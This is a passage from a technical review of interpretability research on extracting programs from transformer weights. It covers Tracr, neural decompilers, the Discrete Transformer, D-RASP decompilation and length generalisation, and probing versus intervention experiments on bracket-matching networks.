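Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler of the same name that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr first works out every value that each variable can take. It then uses hand-designed blocks of weights to translate each element-wise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head. It arranges these blocks in layers so that each variable is computed before any that depend on it. Finally, it reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. For the program above, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold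 the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac`, so anyone can read the value of `is_x` from a single dimension.

### Recovering the program from the weights

Compiled weights are so regular that one could write fixed rules for turning them back into code. But Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, objects that such rules would work only on Tracr's own output. Baker instead trained a neural network, called a meta-model, to read another network's weights and predict its program, hoping that this would extend to less artificial networks. The training programs were random sequences of up to 15 operations, and the test used three kinds of network:

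- Compiled networks have the weights that Tracr produces.
- Compressed networks keep most of those weights, but a trained matrix squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions.
- Imitating networks start from random weights, and training pushes the output of every block towards that of a compiled network.

| Network | Program tokens predicted correctly | Whole programs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
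| Compiled | 73.0% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 66.4% | 0.3% |
| Imitating | 60.2% | 0.0% |

The decline from top to bottom is hard to interpret because Baker's training sets also shrank, from about 900,000 compiled networks to 150,000 separately trained compressed ones and then 71,000 imitating ones. There is also no baseline for a model that ignores the weights and guesses typical code, so it isn't clear how much of the 60% comes from reading the network.

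The score for whole programs is also harsh because it compares them line by line, so a single missing line makes every later line count as wrong, and it gives no credit for a different program that does the same thing. Some of the original code may not even be in the weights, because Tracr merges consecutive element-wise operations into one before it generates the weights. In one of Baker's examples, the original program applies two such operations in a row and the meta-model predicts only one. If Tracr merged the two, no method could recover the original from the weights alone.

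Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, did much better with about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler writes a program one token at a time and sees what it has already written, which Baker's meta-model could not. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced the original exactly in 26% of cases and returned a program with the same outputs in 73%. (The paper's abstract gives more than 30% for exact recovery, but that comes from another test, in which the decompiler saw the correct program up to each token it had to predict. In that test, only 41% of its programs had the right outputs.)

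So in 47% of cases, the decompiler wrote different code that gives the same outputs. In Thurnherr and Riesen's example, the original takes the absolute value of a variable, while the decompiler's version keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The variable is a count and can't be negative, so every intermediate value is the same in both programs. In other cases, the intermediate values may differ. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% had the same code as another.

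The 73% is therefore a black-box score, although the decompiler had full access to the weights. The share of its programs whose variables match the network's must be between 26% and 73%. Thurnherr and Riesen could have measured this share with interchange interventions, since Tracr records where each variable is, but they did not.

*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) mentions that Lauro Langosco (one of Baker's supervisors) and others also generated RASP code from compiled networks. Atkinson tried a simpler task on small recurrent networks with trained weights. Each had learned to accept either any string of a's or only those with an even number of a's. A meta-model learned to tell the two kinds apart from their weights, but it needed more than 100,000 example networks to do it well. Running a network on the single letter "a" would also have distinguished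 them, since only the first kind accepts it.

Another of Atkinson's experiments suggests that meta-models use statistical traces in a network's weights as well as the computation the weights perform. A meta-model had learned to identify which kind of image a classifier was trained to recognise. Atkinson then shuffled the classifier's neurons without rearranging their weights to match, which should make its behaviour random. The meta-model still identified the original kind of image much more often than chance, although less often than before.

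### What compiled weights leave out

Compiled weights are mostly zeros, while the weights of trained transformers are dense and have no obvious structure. Compiling a program into weights shows that a transformer can run that program but, as Huang and colleagues point out, not that trained transformers compute in a way people can interpret.

Lindner and colleagues found that even a little training can change how a compiled network stores its variables. Their network sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many in the list are no larger, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and an attention head then moves it there. Given 3, 1, 2, the places are 3, 1, 2 and the result is 1, 2, 3. The researchers trained only one matrix, which compresses the residual stream, and penalised any difference between the layer outputs of the compressed and original networks.

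The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original has a separate dimension for each possible place, with a 1 in the correct dimension and 0 in the rest, whereas the compressed network seems to store the place as a single number along one dimension.

Whether the compressed network still runs the same program depends on the alignment map. If the program has one variable for the place, a linear map can read it from the network. If the program instead has a true-or-false variable for each possible place, a threshold on the line that encodes the place can identify the first or last place but not one in the middle. Lindner and colleagues take the stricter view that Tracr's labels are no longer exact ground truth after compression. They advise that a method for interpreting networks should pass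 tests on compiled networks, but that passing doesn't fully validate it.

Researchers have since assembled collections of test networks. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. People wrote or checked these programs, so the programs should be more meaningful than random ones, many of which return the same value for every input.

Because compiled weights differ from trained ones, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 semi-synthetic transformers whose circuits are known but whose weights come from training. Each starts from a Tracr program. Before training, each variable in the program is assigned to a part of the new network. The network is then trained until interchange interventions on those parts have the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the program. The ordinary version of this training failed to produce the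 intended circuits, but a stricter version, which also penalises any effect on the answer from parts outside the circuit, succeeded.

Because these networks have known circuits, researchers can use them to rank methods for finding circuits, which would be hard to do with an ordinary language model. On these networks, a method called ACDC identified the true connections substantially better than one called Subnetwork Probing. Sun and Toneva use programs from both collections in their study of shared interpretations.

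These semi-synthetic networks are still very small, and each runs only one algorithm. Training also forced them to have a tidy circuit, which a network that learns only from correct answers may not have. Several programs can fit one network, so a method that returns a program other than the known one hasn't necessarily failed.

### Transformers that train into programs

Compiling a program into a network requires knowing the program beforehand. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) removes this requirement by restricting the transformer's architecture so that software can automatically convert a network trained by ordinary gradient descent into a discrete program that people can read. The variables in these programs generally take values from finite sets, which makes the method awkward for arithmetic on large or fractional numbers.

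Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to real numbers in their Discrete Transformer, which differs from an ordinary transformer in four main ways.

The residual stream is a list of separate numbers instead of a vector in which features overlap. For example, V0 might be the input and V1 the output of the first attention head. Each part of the network adds a new number to the list without changing or mixing the existing ones.

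Each part has to choose which entries to read. It gives every entry a score, and a function S turns the scores W into weights that sum to 1:

u = S(W, τ) h

Here h is the list, u is the number that the part reads, and τ is a temperature that falls from 10 to 0.1 during training. Suppose V0 = 4 has a score of 2 and V1 = 10 has a score of 1. With an ordinary softmax, a temperature of 10 gives them weights of 0.52 and 0.48, so the part reads a blend of about 6.9. At 0.1, V0 has nearly all the weight, so the part reads about 4. Lowering the temperature therefore allows many combinations to be tried early in training and forces a choice of one by the end. The actual function also adds random noise and gradually switches to a version that can give weights of exactly zero.

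An attention head still compares queries with keys, but the same cooling turns it into a pointer, which attends to a single position and copies a number from there unchanged.

The MLP in each layer consists of several sub-MLPs, each of which usually reads two numbers and outputs one. A final output head adds up the variables with learned weights.

Limiting each sub-MLP to two inputs keeps it simple enough to explain, but can be too restrictive. For the parity of the last three bits, a small network with two inputs per sub-MLP had a typical error of 0.47, while allowing three inputs reduced the error almost to zero. Larger limits slightly reduced accuracy on some other tasks, probably because the search for a formula became harder.

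Zhang and colleagues also found that the training error drops while the network's parts still read blends of variables, slightly before the choices of variables become definite. The discreteness therefore comes at least partly from the cooling, not from the task itself.

### From weights to code

The extraction procedure treats the two kinds of part differently.

The procedure tests two hypotheses about where each attention head attends. The first is that the head always attends the same number of positions back, which the procedure tests by checking whether nearly all the attention falls at one distance. The second is that the head selects the largest or smallest number within a certain window, which the procedure tests by comparing the head's selections with the true extremes. Some heads fit neither pattern, but their outputs never affected the final answer in this benchmark. A different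 task may need a new hypothesis. For example, the researchers added one by hand for looking up a value by its key.

The procedure collects each sub-MLP's inputs and outputs and runs symbolic regression on them. It then assembles the program backwards from the output head, dropping variables with very small weights and replacing each remaining variable with its formula or pointer until only the original inputs are left.

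The parity of the last two bits is a short example. If we merge two heads that both fetch the previous bit, the extracted program is

```
V1 = previous value of V0
V3 = 3.57 * (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * V3 + 0.17 * V0 + 0.17 * V1
```

Multiplying this out and rounding gives V0 + V1 − 2·V0·V1, which is 1 exactly when the two bits differ. This formula is much easier to read but describes the hidden states less well. It suggests that the network stores the product of the bits, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The network instead stores V3, which is about −0.01 when both bits are 0, −1.47 when they differ and 0.63 when both are 1. A linear map can convert V3, V0 and V1 into the product, but anyone who wants to change a variable in the network needs the longer version.

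Networks with more parts than they need also produce longer programs, because several heads may fetch the same number. A network with four layers, each with four heads and four sub-MLPs, produced a 78-line program for adding the last two numbers. A penalty on the output weights during training reduced the program to 22 lines.

### Results

The benchmark has 24 tasks with whole-number answers, most of them from the benchmark Michaud and colleagues used for MIPS, and five tasks with continuous values. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their symbolic regression couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes.

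| Task | Accuracy of the Discrete Transformer's program | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, including sums, parity, maximum and the spring | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | failed |
| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 | failed |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | failed |

MIPS solved 21 of these tasks perfectly, and the Discrete Transformer solved 20. MIPS cannot solve the five continuous tasks, which include an exponential moving average and a damped oscillator, because it needs discrete states. The Discrete Transformer's programs had typical errors below 0.01 on those five.

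The two worst results seem to come from failures in training rather than extraction. On the magnetic task, the extracted program had a root mean squared error of 10.6, and the square root of the network's training loss is also 10.6. For division by 3, both figures are 0.47. The program's errors and the network's errors needn't fall on the same inputs, but if they do, the programs accurately describe networks that never learned the task. The accuracy column can't show this because it compares the programs with the correct answers.

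The tasks were also easier in one respect than they were for MIPS, because the Discrete Transformer receives its previous answers as part of its input when a task requires memory. To compute a running total, it only has to add the latest number to the last total, whereas the recurrent networks had to store the total in their hidden state.

This arrangement limits some of the extracted programs to lists of one length. Every list in training had ten numbers, followed by the answers, so when the network predicts an answer, the matching input is always nine positions back. The code contains that 9 as a constant and would fetch the wrong number from a list of eleven. A reader can see what the constant is for and correct it, but the extracted program is less general than a loop from MIPS. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more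 layers as the sequence grows.

### Two ways to find a maximum

By changing the architecture, Zhang and colleagues could make the network learn a different program for the same task. One task is to return the larger of the last two numbers. Normally, an attention head fetches the previous number and a sub-MLP helps to compute

max(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = xₜ₋₁ + ReLU(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

If the previous number is 3 and the current one is 5, this gives 3 + 2 = 5. If the order is reversed, it gives 5 + 0 = 5. The researchers then trained a network without sub-MLPs, which can't do this calculation. Its attention heads learned to point to the larger number and copy it.

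Apart from small numerical errors, the two networks give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so we can't tell from their inputs and outputs which program each one runs, but we can tell from their hidden states. Suppose the current number is 5 and the previous one is either 3 or 2. After the attention layer, all the variables that the copying network holds at the current position are 5 in both cases. But the difference that the arithmetic program needs, xₜ − xₜ₋₁, is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. So, as with the cases program for XOR, no alignment map can match the arithmetic program to the copying network at this point in the network.

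The argument doesn't work in the other direction. The arithmetic network computes the maximum as a weighted sum of its variables, so a linear map can find the maximum in its hidden states, and a program that just fetches the larger number would pass. We can exclude that program only by requiring each program variable to be a single entry in the network's list, since no entry equals the maximum. This requirement is reasonable for the Discrete Transformer, because its parts read and write individual entries, but it would be much harder to defend for an ordinary transformer, where a variable can be spread over many dimensions.

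### Two recurrences for a spring

The other experiment uses the spring task, in which the network predicts an object's position yₜ from the inputs x and the earlier positions. The network normally learns the rule that MIPS also found:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

Zhang and colleagues then hid the last two positions from the network. It learned another rule instead:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

To derive this from the usual rule, write the usual rule for the step before:

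yₜ₋₁ = yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁

Substituting this for yₜ₋₁ in the original gives

yₜ = (yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁) − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

and the two yₜ₋₂ terms cancel. For example, if the object starts at rest at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, both rules give the positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0.

Unlike the two programs for the maximum, these rules agree only if the earlier positions follow the usual rule. Someone who can choose only the inputs x will never see a difference. But the network also takes the earlier positions as input, and a researcher can replace them with false ones. Suppose the last three positions were 1, 1 and 0, xₜ and xₜ₋₁ are both 0, and the researcher changes the 0 in the last position to a 5. The usual rule now predicts 5 − 1 = 4, while the other still predicts −1. This test needs no access to hidden states, because the network's memory is in its input. In a recurrent network that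 carries the positions internally, the same test would require intervening on the hidden state.

In both experiments, the researchers steered the network towards a particular program by removing its sub-MLPs or hiding some of its input. An ordinary transformer trained on the same data might learn either program or a different one, so a program extracted from a Discrete Transformer is poor evidence about how the ordinary transformer works.

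## Decompiling ordinary transformers

Ordinary transformers aren't designed to be readable, so the program one runs has to be extracted from the network. Huang and colleagues did this for small transformers that had GPT-2's architecture and were trained by ordinary gradient descent. They call it decompiling because it is the reverse of Tracr, which compiles a RASP program into weights.

One reason to decompile transformers was to test an idea about length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. Transformers generalise this way on some tasks but not others. Theorists have proposed that they do so when a short RASP program solves the task at every length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls one version of this the C-RASP hypothesis, after a dialect of RASP whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition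 and then compare the counts. Earlier experiments had largely supported the prediction, but a network could generalise without running the short program, so researchers had to extract the program from the weights to check whether it was the short one.

### D-RASP

The programs are written in a new dialect, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). It keeps RASP's three kinds of operation, but `select` gives every pair of positions a score instead of a one or a zero. `aggregate` adds up one or more sets of scores, turns them into weights with a softmax, and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions. Another operation, `project`, turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

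Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. `token` is a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, where the entry for the current token is 1 and the rest are 0. `pos` represents the current position in the same way.

With more descriptive names, this is the program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string:

```
shares = aggregate(token)
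scores = project(shares, same token)
answer = softmax(scores)
```

With no selector, `aggregate` weights all positions equally. For "obro", ignoring the start and end markers, `shares` is 1/2 for o and 1/4 each for b and r. The second line gives each letter a score proportional to its share, so o scores highest. This transformer stores smoothly varying numbers. Michaud and colleagues had suspected that their recurrent networks used such numbers to solve a similar task, but MIPS couldn't handle them.

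### Rewriting an attention head

The first step of decompiling translates the whole network into D-RASP. At the input, the residual stream at position i is E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ, where tᵢ and pᵢ are the values of `token` and `pos`, and the learned matrices E and P turn them into vectors. An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K then scores how strongly position i should attend to position s:

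(E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E tₛ + P pₛ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each one becomes a selector:

| From position i | From position s | Table of scores |
|---|---|---|
| token | token | EᵀQᵀKE |
| token | position | EᵀQᵀKP |
| position | token | PᵀQᵀKE |
| position | position | PᵀQᵀKP |

Because tᵢ and pᵢ each contain a single 1, every term looks up one number in a table. For example, in a head that always attends to the previous position, the last table could have large entries wherever s = i − 1, and the other three would hardly matter.

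The sum of the four selectors gives the head's attention weights. The program uses these weights to compute two averages, a₁ of `token` and a₂ of `pos`. The head's output is VE·a₁ + VP·a₂, where V is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies. Later layers work the same way with more variables, so at every layer the residual stream is a sum of program variables, each multiplied by a matrix that comes from the weights.

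The translation is exact except for layer normalisation, which a transformer applies before each part reads the residual stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result. Before the rescaling, (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (−1, 1). The division isn't linear, so the scores no longer split into separate terms. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the network would give nearly the same answers if it divided by a fixed number. They cite Baroni and others (2025), who found that fine-tuning can make language models satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance.

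### From 16 million lines to three

The exact program becomes far too long to read as layers are added. For the most-frequent-letter task, it has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four such layers. Each of the four heads adds an averaged copy of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The MLP then doubles that number if it has a separate output for each input. Two variables therefore become 20 after one layer and 2,000 after three. In the fourth layer, every head needs a selector for each pair of variables, which makes 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, selectors.

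The second step, pruning, removes whatever the network doesn't need. It replaces a connection with a constant and checks whether the output changes. Huang and colleagues give each connection a trainable gate and train all the gates together to keep the outputs close to the original while leaving as few connections as possible. To avoid writing out the full program, they first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then the separate paths through these parts, and finally the selectors. This training also sets the fixed numbers that replace the standard deviations.

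During pruning, they also try to split each MLP into a sum of single-input functions, which are easier to inspect. Because these functions are newly trained, they may have nothing in common with the original MLP except its effect on the output. Such a sum can't express every function of two inputs, but splitting worked for most MLPs, and 88% of the MLP operations in the published programs have a single input.

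Finally, they try to replace each remaining matrix or function with a primitive, a ready-made operation such as "same token", "previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". This succeeded for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the others from heatmaps and sample inputs.

Decompilation counts as successful if the program has a match accuracy of at least 90%. This test is strict for long outputs, because a mismatch at a single position makes the whole output count as a failure. A program that agreed with the network at 99.9% of positions, with independent errors, would match an entire 150-token output only 86% of the time.

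Some of the published programs fall below the threshold because the last step can reduce accuracy. Primitives lowered match accuracy from 92% to 80% in one program for three interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% in one program for counting. For both tasks, a different network gave a final program above 90%.

Both networks for the most frequent letter ended up with the same three-line program.

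### Counting brackets with fractions

Another network learned strings of nested brackets, with `a` for an opening bracket, `b` for a closing one, and at most four brackets open at once. At every position, it predicts which symbols may come next. Its program has four lines. The first computes the fractions of the symbols so far that are `a`, `b` and the start marker, the second applies a function to these fractions, and the other two turn the result into predictions.

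Each string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share acts as a unit of measurement. Subtracting the share of b from the share of a and dividing by the share of the marker gives the number of open brackets:

| String so far | Share of marker, a, b | Open brackets | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | a or end |
| a | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | a or b |
| aab | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | a or b |
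| aabb | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0 | a or end |
| aaaa | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | b |

Huang and colleagues inspected the function in the second line on sample inputs and found that it allows `a` when fewer than four brackets are open, `b` when at least one is open, and the end of the string when none are.

A finite-state machine could do the same job with five states, one for each number of open brackets. But "a" and "aab" have different shares even though both have one open bracket, and longer strings keep producing new shares. Clustering this variable's values into five groups would therefore probably not recover the five states.

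The program also ignores the order of the symbols. It would allow the string to end after "ba", although "ba" closes a bracket that was never opened. Training and testing used only valid strings, so the match accuracy doesn't show whether the network would make this mistake too.

The networks for maximum depths 2 and 12 gave more complicated versions of this program, in which a and b have unequal weights. The network for depth 3 could not be decompiled.

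### Length generalisation and extractability

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. For each task, they tried many sizes and training settings and kept the network that generalised best. They counted it as length-generalising if it was right on at least 90% of the inputs with 101 to 150 symbols.

| Tasks | Decompiled | Not decompiled |
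|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, length-generalising | 8 | 0 |
| Algorithmic, not length-generalising | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages, length-generalising | 9 | 5 |
| Formal languages, not length-generalising | 0 | 3 |

The eight algorithmic successes include sorting, counting and several kinds of copying. The three failures are parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

Comparisons within a task suggest that these totals don't just reflect some tasks being easier than others. Two networks learned to count from one number to another. Both had one layer with four heads, and they differed only in their learning rate. Both were perfect on training lengths, so their answers on short inputs would not have told them apart. But one got 94.8% of the longest inputs right and the other got none, and only the first could be decompiled.

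A network can also become decompilable only late in training. After 1,400 steps, one network that copies strings that have no repeated tokens was right on 99.9% of training-length strings and 81% of the longest ones, but it couldn't yet be decompiled. It could be decompiled by the end of training, when it scored 99.1% on the longest strings.

The link is weaker across random seeds. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their seed:

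| Task | Length-generalised | Decompiled | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, unique pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, unique tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

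At least three networks gave a program but did not generalise to longer inputs (two on interleaved majorities and one on copying backwards), and at least three others generalised but gave no program. Some of these networks may be close to one of the 90% thresholds.

The last two columns separate ambiguity about where a computation happens from ambiguity about which algorithm the network uses. The ten networks for the most frequent letter kept seven different sets of connections but all gave the same program, because D-RASP programs don't specify which head performs each operation. The copying networks varied more, giving up to four programs for one task. Since these programs came from different networks, each may still be right about its own.

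### What determines the program

The exact rewriting doesn't require a search for an alignment map. Its variables are tokens, positions and averages of them, plus the outputs of MLPs, and the weights determine how they combine into the residual stream. This also avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates that MIPS had to solve with normalisers. If one rotates the residual stream and adjusts every weight to compensate, the rotation cancels out of EᵀQᵀKE and the other three tables. The width of the network doesn't matter either. A 256-dimensional network for finding the most frequent letter and a 16-dimensional network for finding the most frequent bit gave essentially the same program.

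The variables determine the hidden state, whereas an alignment map goes from the hidden state to the variables. The four-layer network has 20,000 variables and only 256 numbers in its residual stream, so one hidden state generally isn't enough to recover all the variables. They come from the input and the attention weights instead.

The lookup tables that let any program fit are therefore impossible here. But the rewriting explains very little by itself, because it exists for any network of this type that satisfies the assumption about layer normalisation, including one that has learned nothing. The more of the program one can delete, the more informative the result is.

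Pruning then trains gates to preserve the network's predictions and selects the shortest program that passes the 90% threshold. This program inherits its variables from the exact one, which is a real restriction, but its success is measured by how well it reproduces the network's outputs. Huang and colleagues don't report how well the remaining variables reconstruct the hidden states.

A stronger penalty on size might have led to a different program from the published one, so *Decompiling Transformers* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues) compares all the pruning runs above 90% match accuracy for 21 networks. For 10 networks, every run gave the same program. For another seven, every run's set of connections either contained the published program's set or was contained in it. For the other four, some runs kept connections that the published program lacks and dropped others that it has. Readers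 can compare programs from different runs on an accompanying website.

Comparison with a black-box method would help measure what the weights contribute. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) describes one that constructs C-RASP programs from positive and negative examples. If it returned the same bracket-counting program from the network's outputs alone, the preference for short programs in a RASP-like language would explain most of the result.

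### Two ways to copy a string

In one case, the weights clearly revealed something that the outputs did not. The task is to copy a string in which single tokens may repeat but no pair of neighbouring tokens does, such as 1 2 1 3. After writing 1 2 1, the network has to find the pair 2 1 in the original string and copy the token that follows, because 1 alone is followed by 2 in one place and by 3 in another.

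Huang and colleagues decompiled the same network at two points in training. After 3,300 steps, the decompiled program used two selectors. One gives more weight to positions where the preceding token is 1, and the other to positions where the token two places back is 2. If each match adds one point, the first 2 in the string scores one and the 3 scores two, so the program copies the 3.

By the end of training, the program instead used an MLP to combine the current token and the two before it into a single variable, with one entry for every possible triple. A single selector compared triples, found the one that began with 2 1, and copied its last token.

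The network's accuracy on the longest strings was 99.8% at the earlier point and 99.7% at the end, so these scores alone would not suggest that anything had changed. MLP splitting worked on the earlier network but not on the later one, which supports the idea that the change is real. However, the later program matches its network on only 91% of strings, compared with 99% for the earlier one, so it may leave out part of what the network does. One could also call both programs the same algorithm, since both search for a matching pair.

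### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues say that their method applies only to length-generalising networks that implement RASP algorithms. They attribute its failure on other networks to the networks themselves, which may rely on a tangle of heuristics that no short program describes. As evidence, they pruned the networks on which the method failed, keeping the original layer normalisation, and most still needed a large share of their connections.

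The test is harder for networks that don't generalise, because the program has to reproduce their mistakes on long inputs rather than just follow the correct rule. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect on training lengths but poor on long inputs, and tried to match them only on inputs up to length 50. Three could then be decompiled, which shows that they have a compact program for short inputs, but that program doesn't explain what they do on longer ones. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once layer normalisation was linear.

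The reading is much less convincing for the five formal languages on which networks generalised but decompilation failed. Short D-RASP programs for all five tasks are easy to find, at least up to the tested length:

- For brackets with a maximum depth of 3, one can change the 4 in the depth-4 program to a 3.
- For bit strings without three zeros in a row, it is enough to look at the current and previous symbols.
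- For repetitions of "aaaa" or "abab", one can use the distance from the start of the string. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted for repetitions of "aa" does this.
- For strings of 0, 1 and 2 in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, one selector can favour later positions and another can rule out the 2s.

The networks may not run these programs. But three of the five have only one layer with one head, and for a network of that size the formula for program length gives 14 lines before any pruning. Decompilation failed there because D-RASP has no operation for layer normalisation, not because the programs would be too long. With such an operation, all three networks would have exact programs of fewer than 20 lines. People might still find them hard to understand, because an MLP counts as one line however complicated its function is.

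Theory gives some support to Huang and colleagues' view of the last language on the list. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which finite-state languages have C-RASP programs. Bracket languages with any fixed maximum depth have them. The last language on the list doesn't, because it requires remembering which of two symbols appeared most recently. Huang and colleagues point out that their failure on this language agrees with that result, and that the network's perfect score may reflect easy test strings. But their proof that D-RASP and C-RASP are equivalent covers only programs without `pos`, with some further restrictions on precision and weights. The program suggested above uses `pos`, so the theory doesn't rule it out for strings of up to 150 symbols.

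A task may have a short program in one language but only long ones in another. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes a task that a single attention head can solve with a residual stream of m + 2 dimensions, while every C-RASP program for it needs a number of counting steps that grows at least as fast as 2ᵐ/m. Going from m = 10 to m = 20 adds ten dimensions to the transformer but multiplies this lower bound by 512. C-RASP needs so many steps because it counts all earlier positions equally, whereas an attention head can choose positions by their content. D-RASP can also choose positions by content, but it may be just as inefficient for computations that depend on layer normalisation.

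A successful decompilation is more informative than a failed one because it produces a program that anyone can test against the network, while a failure may be due to the network, the programming language or the search. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be rewritten as a short RASP program, but they think it may contain short subprograms for particular tasks.

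## What interventions add to recorded activations

Huang and colleagues found a network that tracks the number of open brackets using the share of each symbol. Someone who didn't know its program could train a probe to read that number from the hidden states, but the network might not use what the probe finds. Intervening on those states can test whether it does.

### Readable but possibly unused

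*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) does this with small transformers that have two layers and one attention head per layer, trained on nested brackets of 20 types. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. After `([{`, for example, the top of the stack is `{` and the depth is 3. The networks predicted the right closing bracket at least 98% of the time, even when the matching bracket was at least ten positions back.

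The researchers looked for three variables. A linear probe on the final hidden states predicted the depth with a correlation of 0.67. Another predicted the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs with a correlation of only 0.35. The evidence for the third variable, the top of the stack, was much clearer. At a closing bracket, the second layer placed about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket, compared with 1.3% if its attention were uniform.

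They then removed the directions they had found with the probes, or blocked attention to the top of the stack. The table gives the change in accuracy on distant pairs, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Change | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| Remove 16 distance directions | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| Block attention to the top of the stack | −96.7 | −1.4 |

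Removing the depth direction made no difference in four harder versions of the task. Removing random directions did more damage than removing the distance directions, presumably because the random ones overlapped more with information the network needed, such as each bracket's type.

There is strong evidence that the networks use the top of the stack, but weaker evidence that they don't use depth or distance. The probes read the final hidden states, after the attention head has found the matching bracket. If the researchers also removed the directions there, the experiment can't show whether the attention head needed them earlier. When they removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89, and they conclude that the attention mechanism probably does use this information. However, they report no random control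 for that experiment, and removing any 8 to 32 directions from vectors of this size might do a lot of damage.

A different kind of intervention showed where the network finds the matching bracket. The researchers replaced an opening bracket with one of the wrong type, which made the network's prediction wrong, and then copied in hidden states from the original run at the closing bracket. Copying them before the second layer's attention never restored the right answer, and copying them afterwards always did. Sharma and colleagues point out that the second result is guaranteed, because the rest of the calculation then has the same input as in the original run. Only the failure before that point is evidence that the second layer's attention finds the match. One network trained from a different random start used the first layer's attention instead, so networks can solve even this simple task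 in more than one way.

### Depth in a counting task

Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, found that depth did matter. In this task, several kinds of bracket have to balance separately, so `([)]` is valid. A one-layer transformer predicts which symbols may come next. Singh trained a linear probe to read the depth of one kind of bracket, took the probe's strongest direction w, and removed it from the hidden state h:

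h′ = h − α(w·h)w

Setting α = 1 removes the direction completely. This reduced the share of strings the network got entirely right to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Accuracy at individual positions fell less, because a single mistake makes the whole string count as wrong.

The two tasks explain much of the difference. In Singh's task, an opening bracket is always allowed, and a closing bracket is allowed exactly when its depth is above zero, so the answer can be read almost directly from the depths. In the other task, the answer depends on the type of the last open bracket, which can't be determined from the depth.

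Singh's intervention also supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Singh changed only the final hidden states and passed them straight to the output layer. That layer is linear apart from a final squashing function, so the final hidden states must encode whether each depth is zero in a form that a linear layer can use, and removing that information was bound to hurt performance. The experiment doesn't show how the network calculated the depths. A network that worked with shares of symbols, like the one Huang and colleagues decompiled, could fail the same way. Singh suggests intervening in the middle of the network as the next step.

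### Four programs for checking a price

Interventions can also help choose between whole programs. *Interpretability at Scale* tried this in 2023 on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asks the model to say yes only if an item costs between, say, 3.50 and 8.50 dollars, and then gives an amount. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four programs that are always right and tested the variables of each:

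| Program | Variables tested | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
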